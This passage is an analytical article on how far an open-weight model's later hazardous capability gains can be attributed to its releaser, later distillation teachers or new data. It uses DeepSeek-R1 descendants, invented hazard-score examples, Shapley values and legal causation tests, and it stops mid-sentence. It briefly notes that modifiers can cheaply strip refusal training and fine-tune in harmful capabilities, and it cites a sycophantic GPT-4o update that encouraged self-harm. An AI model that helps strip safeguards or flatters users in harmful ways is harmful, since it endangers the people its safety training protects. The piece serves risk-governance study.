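# Attributing an open model's later capability gains to the released weights, later teachers or new data

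## How an open model gains capability after release, and why the source of the gain matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download. People who download it can run it or train it further. If they train it on a stronger model's answers, or on data its developer never used, it may gain abilities it lacked at release. Some of these could be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Attribution means determining how much of the gain came from the original release and how much from what other people added. The answer affects how far below a dangerous level of capability a model should be before its developer publishes it.

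### Released weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model learns them in training from numerous examples, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reported on open models under Executive Order 14110. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, or it can put them online. Here, "released weights" are weights that a developer has published and cannot take back, and the "releaser" is that developer.

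Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer withdraw a faulty version from use, as it could with a model it runs on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written.

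Taking the file off a hosting site does little once other people hold copies. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA notes was designed to prevent control by any single party. Legal tools such as takedown requests may have more effect on very large or heavily used models, because these more often run in commercial data centres. Even so, nobody can count on recalling a released model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, concludes that if a developer finds a released model unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, because the release cannot be reversed.

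### Training a released model further

A modifier is anyone who trains released weights further, and the resulting model is a descendant. Customising a model this way takes much less skill, money and computing power than building one from scratch, and NTIA expects the difference to grow.

One common method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. The modifier puts a large set of questions to the teacher and saves the answers, often with the written reasoning. The modifier then discards the bad answers and trains the released weights to reproduce the good ones. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights.

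New data can also raise a model's capability without any teacher. A modifier might gather technical documents that the releaser left out of the original training, or write problems with checkable answers and reward the model for solving them. In practice the two routes mix, since choosing which questions to send to a teacher is itself a contribution of data. Below, "later inputs" means teachers, data and training methods that were not available when the weights were released.

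Further training can also make a model seem more capable without adding any capability. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a modifier can undo that training cheaply. The model may then give answers it could have given all along. Casper and colleagues list removing safeguards and adding harmful capabilities as separate ways that users can modify open models. Only added capabilities raise a question about later teachers and data.

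Tse and colleagues sort the likely users of an open model into four tiers, from ordinary users, who change nothing, to well-resourced actors with the means of a developer team. They stress that the tiers interact, because a single professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run directly.

### Who supplied what: the DeepSeek-R1 descendants

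In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in a long written chain of reasoning before it answers. The company also released six smaller models, which it made by taking weights that Alibaba and Meta had already published and training them on text from its own models. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the starting point of each smaller model.

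| Descendant | Released weights it started from | Releaser |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta |

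DeepSeek supplied everything after that, namely roughly 800,000 training examples and the training runs, which went through the examples two or three times. About 600,000 of the examples were worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. "R1's outputs" therefore includes contributions from more than one model, as well as a good deal of selection by DeepSeek's staff. Creating the whole set took about 5,000 GPU hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $10,000, a cost that was so low because the teacher already existed.

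Three parties have a stake in a case like this. The releaser wants to know how much of the descendant's ability will count against the original release. The teacher's owner made a stronger model available for others to learn from, intentionally or not. The modifier created the descendant by training the released model on the teacher's outputs. In the January 2025 release, Alibaba and Meta were the releasers, and DeepSeek was both the teacher's owner and the modifier.

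The last two roles often belong to different people. DeepSeek released R1 under the very permissive MIT licence and announced that others could use its outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment* (2025) describes two models, Bespoke-Stratos-7B and OpenThinker-7B, that groups outside DeepSeek trained on examples distilled from R1. It also presents two further models, trained on the same sets of examples with the paper's own method. For these further models, one organisation supplied the teacher, others prepared the data, and yet another did the training. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often pass through many such stages, in several jurisdictions, and that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

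DeepSeek set out to improve the six descendants in mathematics, programming and science, and none of them is a known weapon. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the descendants outperformed the instruction-tuned models from the same families. But better general reasoning can also make a model more dangerous. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's stronger reasoning makes the dangerous plans it can produce under attack more workable, and that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections. A modifier with no interest in weapons could therefore raise a model's score on a test for dangerous abilities.

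### Scores, thresholds and margins

A hazard test is a set of tasks whose score is used to estimate a dangerous ability. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that hazardous biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that the best models on the task came within five points of the estimate for human experts. Such a score is indirect evidence, since someone with good troubleshooting advice still has to do the laboratory work, but people can use it to compare a model with later models built from it.

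The threshold is the score above which a model is too dangerous to be openly available. Somebody has to choose it, preferably before seeing the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces part of the European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers and acceptance criteria in a written framework, and to confirm that framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market.

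The release-day score is the highest score on the hazard test that the releaser can get from the weights with the means available at release. The definition uses the highest score because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, and its low score is very weak evidence of what the weights contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to examine it under malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it.

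Growth is the descendant's score minus the release-day score, so a careless release-day test inflates it. If the releaser never tried to fine-tune the model, some of what the weights could already do will be mistaken for gains from a later teacher. This makes past releases hard to study. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. They also note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can lift it significantly above its advertised capabilities. For most older models, then, the published score is at best a lower limit on the release-day score.

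The margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's release-day score and the threshold, to allow for growth and for errors in testing. Suppose a hazard test runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and a developer releases a model that scores 40. A year later, a modifier trains the model on the outputs of a new and much stronger teacher, and the descendant scores 70. The 30 points of growth exceed the 20-point margin and put the descendant over the threshold.

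In this invented example, the developer left a margin of 20 points, and the model's descendant gained 30. Whether the margin was large enough depends on how much of that growth the developer has to cover, which no hazard test measures. If the developer has to cover all of it, the margin was too small, and nothing that scored above 30 should have been published. If the developer has to cover none of it, a model scoring just under 60 would have been acceptable, apart from an allowance for testing error. If the developer has to cover half, the required margin is 15 points and the actual release passes. The verdict changes at two-thirds of the growth, which is 20 points.

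Existing guidance does not give that share. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger line at a lower as-released capability than a closed model, which in effect asks for a margin. They leave the margin's size to a holistic judgment about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could absorb the harm. This advice is reasonable, but a developer whose model scores 40 points against a line of 60 could follow it and still not know whether to publish.

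### Cause, responsibility and margin

Much of the difficulty comes from treating three separate questions as one.

What caused the gain is a factual question that experiments can address, at least in principle. Someone can train the same weights without the teacher, or different weights with it, and compare the scores. The gain may not divide neatly between the weights and the teacher, because both may have been necessary for the same points.

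Responsibility for the gain depends on what each party knew, permitted and could have prevented. Two teacher models might add the same number of points to a descendant's score. One owner, like DeepSeek, has invited others to distil its model, while the other has forbidden it and a modifier has used the outputs anyway, as some AI companies say has happened to them. Few people would judge the two owners alike, even though their models contributed equally to the gain. Releasers also have some influence over the capabilities that others add later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data. The model became more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after the initial training.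 A releaser who could have filtered the data this way but didn't has a weaker case for saying that the modifier is solely responsible.

A releaser has to decide how much safety margin to leave before any capability growth has happened, so the decision rests on a forecast. The margin can be needed even when the releaser would not be to blame for the later gains, just as a dam has to withstand floods that are not the engineer's fault. A court might one day hold the modifier wholly responsible for a dangerous descendant of the model, but the descendant would still be in circulation. Conversely, a releaser's weights may have been the direct source of a descendant that a wider margin would not have prevented, because the modifier would have started from some other open model.

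Concluding that the releaser needed no margin because a modifier produced the gain requires a further premise. So does concluding that the releaser is to blame for all of the gain because it could not have happened without the released weights. People tend to leave these premises unstated.

There is still a practical reason to answer the causal question first. NTIA warns that evidence of a model's risks may appear only after its release, when restricting that model is no longer much use. Before release, a developer can study how earlier models gained capability. If most of those gains came from later teachers, the forecast for the next model should be based on the teachers likely to appear in the years after its release. If they came mostly from the released weights, the developer can learn more by testing its own model harder.

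## Choosing what to compare the release with

To estimate how much of a hazard came from a release, we need a counterfactual, which is an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. One possibility is that the teacher never appeared. Another is that the releaser kept the weights private, leaving modifiers with either nothing to train or some other open model. Each counterfactual gives a different figure for the same release, and more careful testing won't make the figures agree.

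### An invented example with a substitute

Suppose the invented model that scored 40 on release day, against a threshold of 60, has a descendant that scores 65, a gain of 25 points. Another developer has also published a slightly weaker open model. This is a substitute, meaning modifiers would have used it if the releaser had held its own model back. The hazard scores below are all invented.

| What modifiers have to work with | Hazard score |
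|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The later teacher's outputs, without open weights | 10 |
| The released weights on release day | 40 |
| The released weights and the later teacher | 65 |
| The substitute, without the teacher | 35 |
| The substitute and the later teacher | 55 |

People with the teacher's outputs but no open weights could still train a weak model from scratch, so the score in that case is 10 rather than zero. The same outputs raise the released weights' score by 25 points and the substitute's by 20.

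### Removing the teacher or the release

The usual way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see what changes. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as the world's value with an agent minus its value without that agent. For a hazard score, this difference is the but-for contribution, or how much the score would fall if one contributor were removed and the rest stayed.

Without the teacher, the score falls from 65 to 40. The teacher's but-for contribution is therefore 25, which leaves 40 for the weights. Releasers have reason to like this comparison because it attributes to the release only what it scored on release day and attributes all later gains to someone else.

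If modifiers had the teacher but not the release, and had no substitute for it, the score would fall from 65 to 10. The release therefore has a but-for contribution of 55 points, which covers its own 40 points and 15 of the 25 points of growth.

Both calculations are correct, but the teacher's 25 points and the release's 55 add up to 80, while the descendant scored only 65. The difference arises because 15 points are counted twice. The weights alone reach 40 and the teacher's outputs alone reach 10, but together they reach 65, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate scores. Those 15 points disappear if either the weights or the teacher's outputs are removed, so each but-for contribution includes all of them.

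This is a known weakness of the method. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing the blame when a team of agents falls short of the best result it could have achieved. It shows that but-for scores can add up to more than the whole shortfall. The scores can also add up to very little when no agent could have improved the result without the others changing too.

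We can therefore safely say that the teacher added 25 points to this model. Attributing the other 40 to the released weights involves a further choice to credit the teacher with all 15 joint points. The release gets 55 if those points are credited to it instead.

### Letting modifiers use the substitute

The figure of 55 assumes that modifiers would have had no open weights without this release. That might be true of a model far ahead of every other open one. More often, modifiers have a choice, as DeepSeek did between Alibaba's weights and Meta's.

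If the releaser withholds the weights and modifiers train the substitute instead, they reach 55, so the release accounts for 65 − 55 = 10 points. Five of these were already present on release day, when the released weights scored 40 and the substitute 35. The other five came from later training, because the teacher adds 25 points to the released model and only 20 to the substitute. The comparison doesn't attribute the remaining 55 points to any source. Modifiers would have reached 55 without the release, but that doesn't mean the teacher produced all of those points.

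This is usually the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to publish. If the substitute is already public and will stay public, withholding the new model lowers the most dangerous descendant's score from 65 to 55, but no further. Assessments of "marginal risk" make this kind of comparison.

The answer depends heavily on whether modifiers would have switched. If the probability of a switch is p, the expected score without the release is 55p + 10(1 − p), so the release accounts for 55 − 45p points. That is 10 points if the switch is certain, 23.5 if its probability is 70%, and 55 if it is impossible. A releaser who points to a substitute should therefore have some evidence that modifiers could run it, were allowed to use it and would have made the effort to switch.

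In this example, the ten-point difference spans the threshold of 60, since the substitute's descendant scores 55 and the release's descendant scores above 60. A release can therefore make a small difference to a score and still determine whether an openly available model is above the threshold.

"Without the release" also leaves open what the releaser would have done instead. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, an article on American tort law, argues that an inquiry into causes should focus on the wrongful aspect of what someone did. If the complaint is that the releaser left hazardous material in the training data, the natural comparison is a release with that material filtered out. Suppose the filtered model would have reached only 45 with the later teacher, 20 points below the actual result. Modifiers who found it disappointing would have turned to the substitute and reached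 55, so filtering would have lowered the result by only 10 points, the same as not publishing at all. A good substitute limits the effect of any precaution a single releaser takes.

### Charging the release with a forecast

All of these figures use scores that nobody could have known on release day, because the teacher came later. Another approach is to charge the release with its release-day score plus the growth that somebody could have foreseen at the time. Suppose a forecast on release day put the growth at 15 points. The release then answers for 40 + 15 = 55 of the 65 points, and the remaining 10 count as unforeseen. (The match with the 55 from removing the release altogether is an accident of the numbers.)

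*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) distinguishes two senses of causation when dividing damages between wrongdoers. Looking back, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, while looking forward, an act causes harm if it makes the harm more likely. Removing the teacher or the release from the comparison is backward-looking, whereas a forecast is forward-looking and depends on probabilities. For example, a forecast of 15 points might average a 60% chance of a teacher that adds 25 points and a 40% chance of no useful teacher.

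The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern separate the two views in a similar way in *Responsibility and Blame*. They base responsibility on what actually happened, and blame on the responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In one of their examples, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet is fully responsible for the prisoner's death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth.

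A releaser held responsible for forecast growth is in a similar position to the marksmen. The release is assigned 15 points of growth whether or not the teacher arrives. This is awkward when dividing up an existing hazard, because a release with no growth would still be assigned 15 points. For this purpose, the assigned amount needs to be capped at the actual growth. A margin needs no such cap because it is based on a forecast anyway.

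A forecast also depends on whose expectations it uses. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. Similarly, a releaser who never considered later teachers might sincerely have expected no growth. Using that expectation would reward releasers for not looking into what might follow, so the 15 points should represent what a competent forecaster could have predicted with the information available. Whether foreseeability is a fair standard for releasers is a separate question about responsibility.

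### Sharing the total

The 15 joint points cause most of the problems in the backward-looking comparisons. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for cooperative games is a standard way to divide these points. A contributor's Shapley share is the average score it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

With two contributors there are only two orders. If the weights come first, they take the score from 0 to 40, and the teacher then adds 25. If the teacher comes first, it takes the score from 0 to 10, and the weights then add 55. The averages are:

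- Weights: (40 + 55) / 2 = 47.5
- Teacher: (25 + 10) / 2 = 17.5

The two shares add up to the final score of 65. The weights scored 40 on release day, so they get credit for 7.5 of the 25 points of later growth, and the teacher gets credit for 17.5. In effect, each contributor gets credit for what it could score alone plus half of the 15 joint points.

For any number of contributors, the formula is

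share of i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes contributor i. v(S) is the score the group reaches, s is the number of contributors in it, and n is the total number of contributors. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S arrive first, then i, then the contributors outside S.

One objection to averaging over different orders is that the weights did come first, so the other orders never happened. Ferey and Dehez consider the same point for a victim whom two people injure in turn, the second making the first injury worse. They write that making each person pay for the damage their own act added looks natural but isn't necessarily fair. The first injurer may owe part of the later damage too, because without the first injury there would have been nothing to make worse.

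They propose that, in a fair division, each party should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused. In the invented example, these limits give the weights between 40 and 55 points of credit and the teacher between 10 and 25. The Shapley shares are halfway between the limits. Any division within the limits gives the weights 40 + 15w points, where w is the fraction of the 15 joint points credited to the weights. Measuring the teacher's contribution by removing it sets w to 0, and measuring the release's contribution by removing it without a substitute sets w to 1.

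Courts sometimes choose their own w. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case that Ferey and Dehez analyse, an employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on her employer's badly kept forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at a further £112,008. It made the bank pay for all of the fall and 25% of the amputation. The hospital had to pay the other 75% because its negligence was much more to blame for the loss of the leg. The same proportions would give the released weights 40 + 3.75 = 43.75 points.

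An unequal split of this kind reflects conduct as well as causation. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) treats what each party caused and how badly each behaved as separate bases for dividing damage. Equal splitting leaves conduct out, so the 7.5 points of growth are a purely causal figure.

The comparisons give the following results for the invented example.

| Comparison | Points charged to the release | Part of that which is growth |
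|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher | 40 | 0 |
| Remove the release, with no substitute | 55 | 15 |
| Remove the release, and modifiers use the substitute | 10 | 5 |
| Charge foreseeable growth | 55 | 15 |
| Shapley shares of weights and teacher | 47.5 | 7.5 |

Ferey and Dehez use the economist Peyton Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley rule is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who add equally to every group must receive equal shares, and a contributor's share must not fall if none of its added scores falls. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue from similar conditions that companies in a price-fixing cartel should use Shapley shares to divide the compensation they owe.

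Shapley shares can still give odd results. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an agent can receive a larger share of the blame after changing its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result. Something similar can happen with hazard scores. Suppose the releaser had trained the model differently, so that it scored 44 on release day but only 63 after training on the teacher's outputs. The final hazard would be two points lower, but the weights' share would rise from 47.5 to (44 + 53) / 2 = 48.5. This rise can be defended, since the new version is more dangerous than the original without the teacher. But a releaser who cared only about keeping its share low would still have a reason to prefer the original, which ends up more hazardous.

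The rule also needs a score for every combination of contributors. Two contributors have four combinations, counting the empty one, and ten contributors have 1,024. Nobody will have built several of these combinations, so their scores are estimates. Triantafyllou and colleagues found in simulations that methods that assign more of the total blame are typically less robust to uncertainty about what the agents did.

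### An unused model that receives credit

The Shapley calculation has so far left out the substitute, which is now included as a third contributor. Either set of weights scores the same as before, alone or with the teacher, and having both sets is no better than having the better one. The two sets of weights therefore score 40 together, and all three contributors score 65. The contributors can be added in six orders, and the score each one adds is shown below.

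| Order of joining | Released weights | Teacher | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, teacher, substitute | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Weights, substitute, teacher | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Teacher, weights, substitute | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Teacher, substitute, weights | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Substitute, weights, teacher | 5 | 25 | 35 |
| Substitute, teacher, weights | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| **Average** | **26.7** | **19.2** | **19.2** |

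The substitute receives 19.2 points, as many as the teacher, although nobody trained it and no part of it is in the descendant. The released weights drop from 47.5 to 26.7 points, less than they scored alone on release day. This is because the substitute gets credit for points that would otherwise go to the released weights whenever it comes before them in the order.

Adding more unused models makes this worse, because the release's share keeps falling even though neither the release nor the descendant changes. The share falls to 20 with a second substitute that has the same scores as the first, and it approaches 7.5 as the number of substitutes grows.

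Ferey and Dehez's limits also fail here, because no division of the points can satisfy both. The released weights should get at least 40 points, because they score 40 alone. They should also get at most 10, because they add only 10 to the substitute and the teacher.

Defenders of the rule argue, among other things, that the substitute should get a share. One of Napel and Welter's conditions gives nothing to a party who never makes a difference, but the substitute would have provided 45 points if the teacher had been there and the release had not. On this view, the share measures how much a contributor could have mattered, and a release that others could easily have replaced matters less.

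That may be a sensible measure of importance, but it is a strange account of where this descendant's abilities came from. It is better to leave the substitute off the list. In Ferey and Dehez's model, the players are the wrongdoers involved in the case, not people who might have injured the victim but didn't. With only the actual contributors on the list, the shares go back to 47.5 and 17.5.

Leaving the substitute off the list can mean two things, however. The calculation might ignore it, as the original one did. Or it might treat the substitute as part of the background, available throughout. In that case the score starts at 35. If the weights join first, they add 5 points and the teacher then adds 25. If the teacher joins first, it adds 20 and the weights then add 10. The release's share is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, the teacher's is 22.5, and the remaining 35 belong to the background.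 (This 7.5 is the release's entire share, unlike the 7.5 points of growth above.)

The same rule has now attributed 47.5, 26.7 and 7.5 points to the same release. Applying it still requires arguing about counterfactuals, because someone has to decide what counts as a contributor, although its supporters sometimes present it as a way to avoid that argument. The version that includes only the weights and the teacher is the easiest to defend for tracing the abilities of an actual descendant. Sharing is the wrong method for deciding whether to publish, and the 10-point difference from using the substitute is more informative.

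Sempere replies that the alternative, counting but-for contributions, is worse. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a but-for contribution of zero even though they plainly produced it. The Shapley rule gives each half.

### When either release would have been enough

Hazardous models can have the same problem as calculus. Suppose the invented example is unchanged except that the substitute also reaches 65 with the later teacher. Removing the release then leaves the score at 65, so its but-for contribution is zero. Both developers can correctly say this about their own model, yet if neither had released its model, the score would have been 10.

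This is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one cause and any of them would have been enough. The standard legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Ferey and Dehez note that defendants in such cases have argued that they owe the victim nothing, since the house would have burned anyway. The but-for test supports that argument. Justia's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a page of notes on a California jury instruction, quotes a 2013 ruling that conduct isn't a substantial factor in a harm that would have happened without it.

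Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, say that the but-for test dominates modern philosophy, law and economics but is inadequate. They favour the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends the test to the Scottish courts as a promising alternative to their current approach.

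Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the others would not have been enough without it. It doesn't matter whether some other set would also have produced the outcome. For one of the merging fires, the set includes that fire, oxygen, something to burn along the way and a house still standing when the fire arrives, but leaves out the other fire. If the included fire is removed, the remaining conditions aren't enough to destroy the house, so that fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the other fire.

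Suppose the outcome is that a model scoring above 60 is openly available. Suppose also that modifiers train both the released model and the substitute on the teacher's outputs and post both descendants, each scoring 65. One set of conditions sufficient for the outcome contains the released weights, the teacher's outputs and the training run that combined them. Another contains the substitute, the same outputs and a separate training run. Both releases are therefore causes, and neither developer can avoid attribution by citing the other's release.

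Suppose instead that modifiers only ever train the released weights. Wright requires every condition in the set to have actually occurred, so the set containing the substitute is incomplete because nobody carried out the training run. A fire that reaches the house after it has burned down would have been enough to destroy it, but didn't. The unused substitute is in the same position, so the NESS test excludes it and still counts the release as a cause. The Shapley rule could do this only if someone chose the contributors first.

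Wright also applies the test to cases where each contribution is tiny. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek. No discharge would have done harm alone, but together their stench ruined the land downstream. Fewer mills would have been enough to cause the injury, but each was necessary to some set that was just large enough. The court held that all of them had caused it. Similarly, a modifier might train the descendant on the outputs of 26 teachers when any 20 would have taken it past 60. All 26 teachers would be causes under the test, even though none was necessary or sufficient on its own.

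Releasers might also argue that their weights only sat on a website while modifiers did the work. Wright discusses a similar case, in which a chain can hold 200 pounds until one person lets a link rust, reducing its strength to 150 pounds. Another person then hangs 220 pounds on the chain, and it breaks at the rusty link. The rust is a passive condition, but it contributed to the break, and Wright sees no justification for limiting causes to active forces.

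The NESS test only determines whether a contributor is a cause, so a teacher that supplied a handful of examples can pass it just as the weights that made the whole descendant possible can. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the contributor. Anything that isn't a cause gets zero.

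They explain it with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

Two descendants are in circulation, both above 60, so removing one would make the outcome depend on the other. Because this takes one change, each release has a degree of responsibility of one half. If there were ten such releases, each would have a degree of one tenth.

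The release and the substitute each get a degree of responsibility of one half only if modifiers used both models. If they used only the release, the case resembles another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's throw has a degree of zero. Suzy's has a degree of 1 if the analysis allows for Billy missing, and one half if Billy never misses. Likewise, the unused substitute gets zero. The release gets 1 if modifiers might not have used the substitute without it, and one half if they certainly would have.

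These degrees are not shares of a score. With the original numbers, where the substitute stops at 55, crossing the threshold depends on both the release and the teacher. Each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2, so multiplying the 25 points of growth by these degrees would be meaningless. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that it treats the only voter in a 1–0 election like a voter in the majority of a 100–99 one. They add that American tort law often holds a wrongdoer no less responsible when another also caused the injury.

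Some evidence suggests that the measure describes how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, reports an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the participants' judgements more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did, though this doesn't show that the judgements are fair.

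The problem with dividing responsibility by the number of releases is that each developer's share shrinks as more developers release models. If twenty developers each publish a model that modifiers turn into something dangerous, each has a twentieth of the responsibility, and a twenty-first developer could join them and take on only a small share. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a hundred fishermen share a lake and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Individually, the fishermen are almost blameless, because each correctly believed that holding back would change nothing.

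Friedenberg and Halpern assess the group first. They calculate how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, then reduce the blame to account for the cost of coordinating. The group's blameworthiness is the drop in probability multiplied by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost and N sets how much cost should count as an excuse. They then divide this blameworthiness among the members with the Shapley rule.

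Suppose the two developers in the invented example could have agreed to filter their training data. Filtering would have cut the chance of a descendant above 60 from 100% to 20%, at a cost equal to a quarter of N. Their joint blameworthiness is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Neither could have lowered the chance alone, so each bears half of that, or 0.3. Blameworthiness would be lower for rivals in different countries who could hardly have agreed to filter, even if their models' descendants were just as dangerous.

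## Measuring contributions by swapping the weights, the teacher and the data

The invented example gave a score for every combination of weights and teacher. In practice, researchers have to train a model with each combination to get its score. They use a swap design, in which they change one ingredient of a descendant (the weights, the teacher or the data), keep the others the same and measure how much the score changes.

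### How a swap design works

A useful design needs at least two bases, or sets of weights to start training from. One should be the release under examination and the other a substitute.

1. Pick two or more teachers and have each of them answer the same questions.
2. Train every base on every teacher's answers, with the same number of examples and the same training settings throughout.
3. For each base, add a control that has no teacher.
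4. Repeat each training run a few times, since chance affects the results.
5. Give all the models the same test with the same prompts.

The teacher's effect is the change in score when one teacher replaces another, or when a teacher is added where there was none. The base's effect is the change in score when one base replaces another. The interaction is how much the teacher's effect differs between bases.

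The invented example is a small design of this kind. The teacher raises the score of the released weights from 40 to 65 and that of the substitute from 35 to 55, gains of 25 and 20 points that average 22.5. Choosing the released weights over the substitute adds 5 points without the teacher and 10 with it, or 7.5 on average. The interaction is the difference between the teacher's two gains, 5 points. The two averages equal the Shapley shares from the calculation that treated the substitute as part of the background, because both methods average over the same cases. Measuring the interaction doesn't determine how to divide credit for those 5 points between the weights and the teacher.

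The teacher's measured effect also depends on what counts as "no teacher", so a thorough design has two controls. One is the untouched base. The difference from this control includes everything the modifier did, such as choosing the questions and running the training. The other is the same base trained on the same questions, but with answers written by people or by the base itself. The difference from this control comes closer to the effect of the teacher alone.

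Fixed settings also have a drawback, because settings that suit one base may suit another badly, and a real modifier would adjust them. They make sense for attribution, since otherwise the models would also differ in their settings. But a releaser who wants to know the worst a modifier could do should look for the settings that work best on its own model.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) carried out a large version of this design. They had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's answers, repeating everything three times. The score is the average accuracy on four mathematics tests. Four of the 55 pairings show how to read the results.

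| Base | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Trained on QwQ-32B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 27.1 |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba with about a twentieth as many parameters as R1. Replacing R1 with QwQ as the teacher adds 5.4 points to the Qwen base and takes 1.0 from the Llama base, so the better teacher depends on the base, and the interaction is 6.4 points.

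Averaged over all 11 teachers, the five bases' scores range from 23.0 to 71.5. Averaged over the five bases, the teachers' scores range only from 32.4 to 50.4. The range for bases is more than twice as wide, but all these scores were measured after training, so the differences between bases include whatever the bases could already do. A base that started 40 points ahead and learned nothing would still appear to make a large contribution. The ranges also depend on which models the researchers happened to include. Dividing up the growth, rather than the final score, requires scores from the untouched bases as controls.

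### Performance gap recovered

Points on one test are hard to compare with points on another. Researchers therefore often divide a descendant's gain by the distance between its base and its teacher. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, call the result "performance gap recovered":

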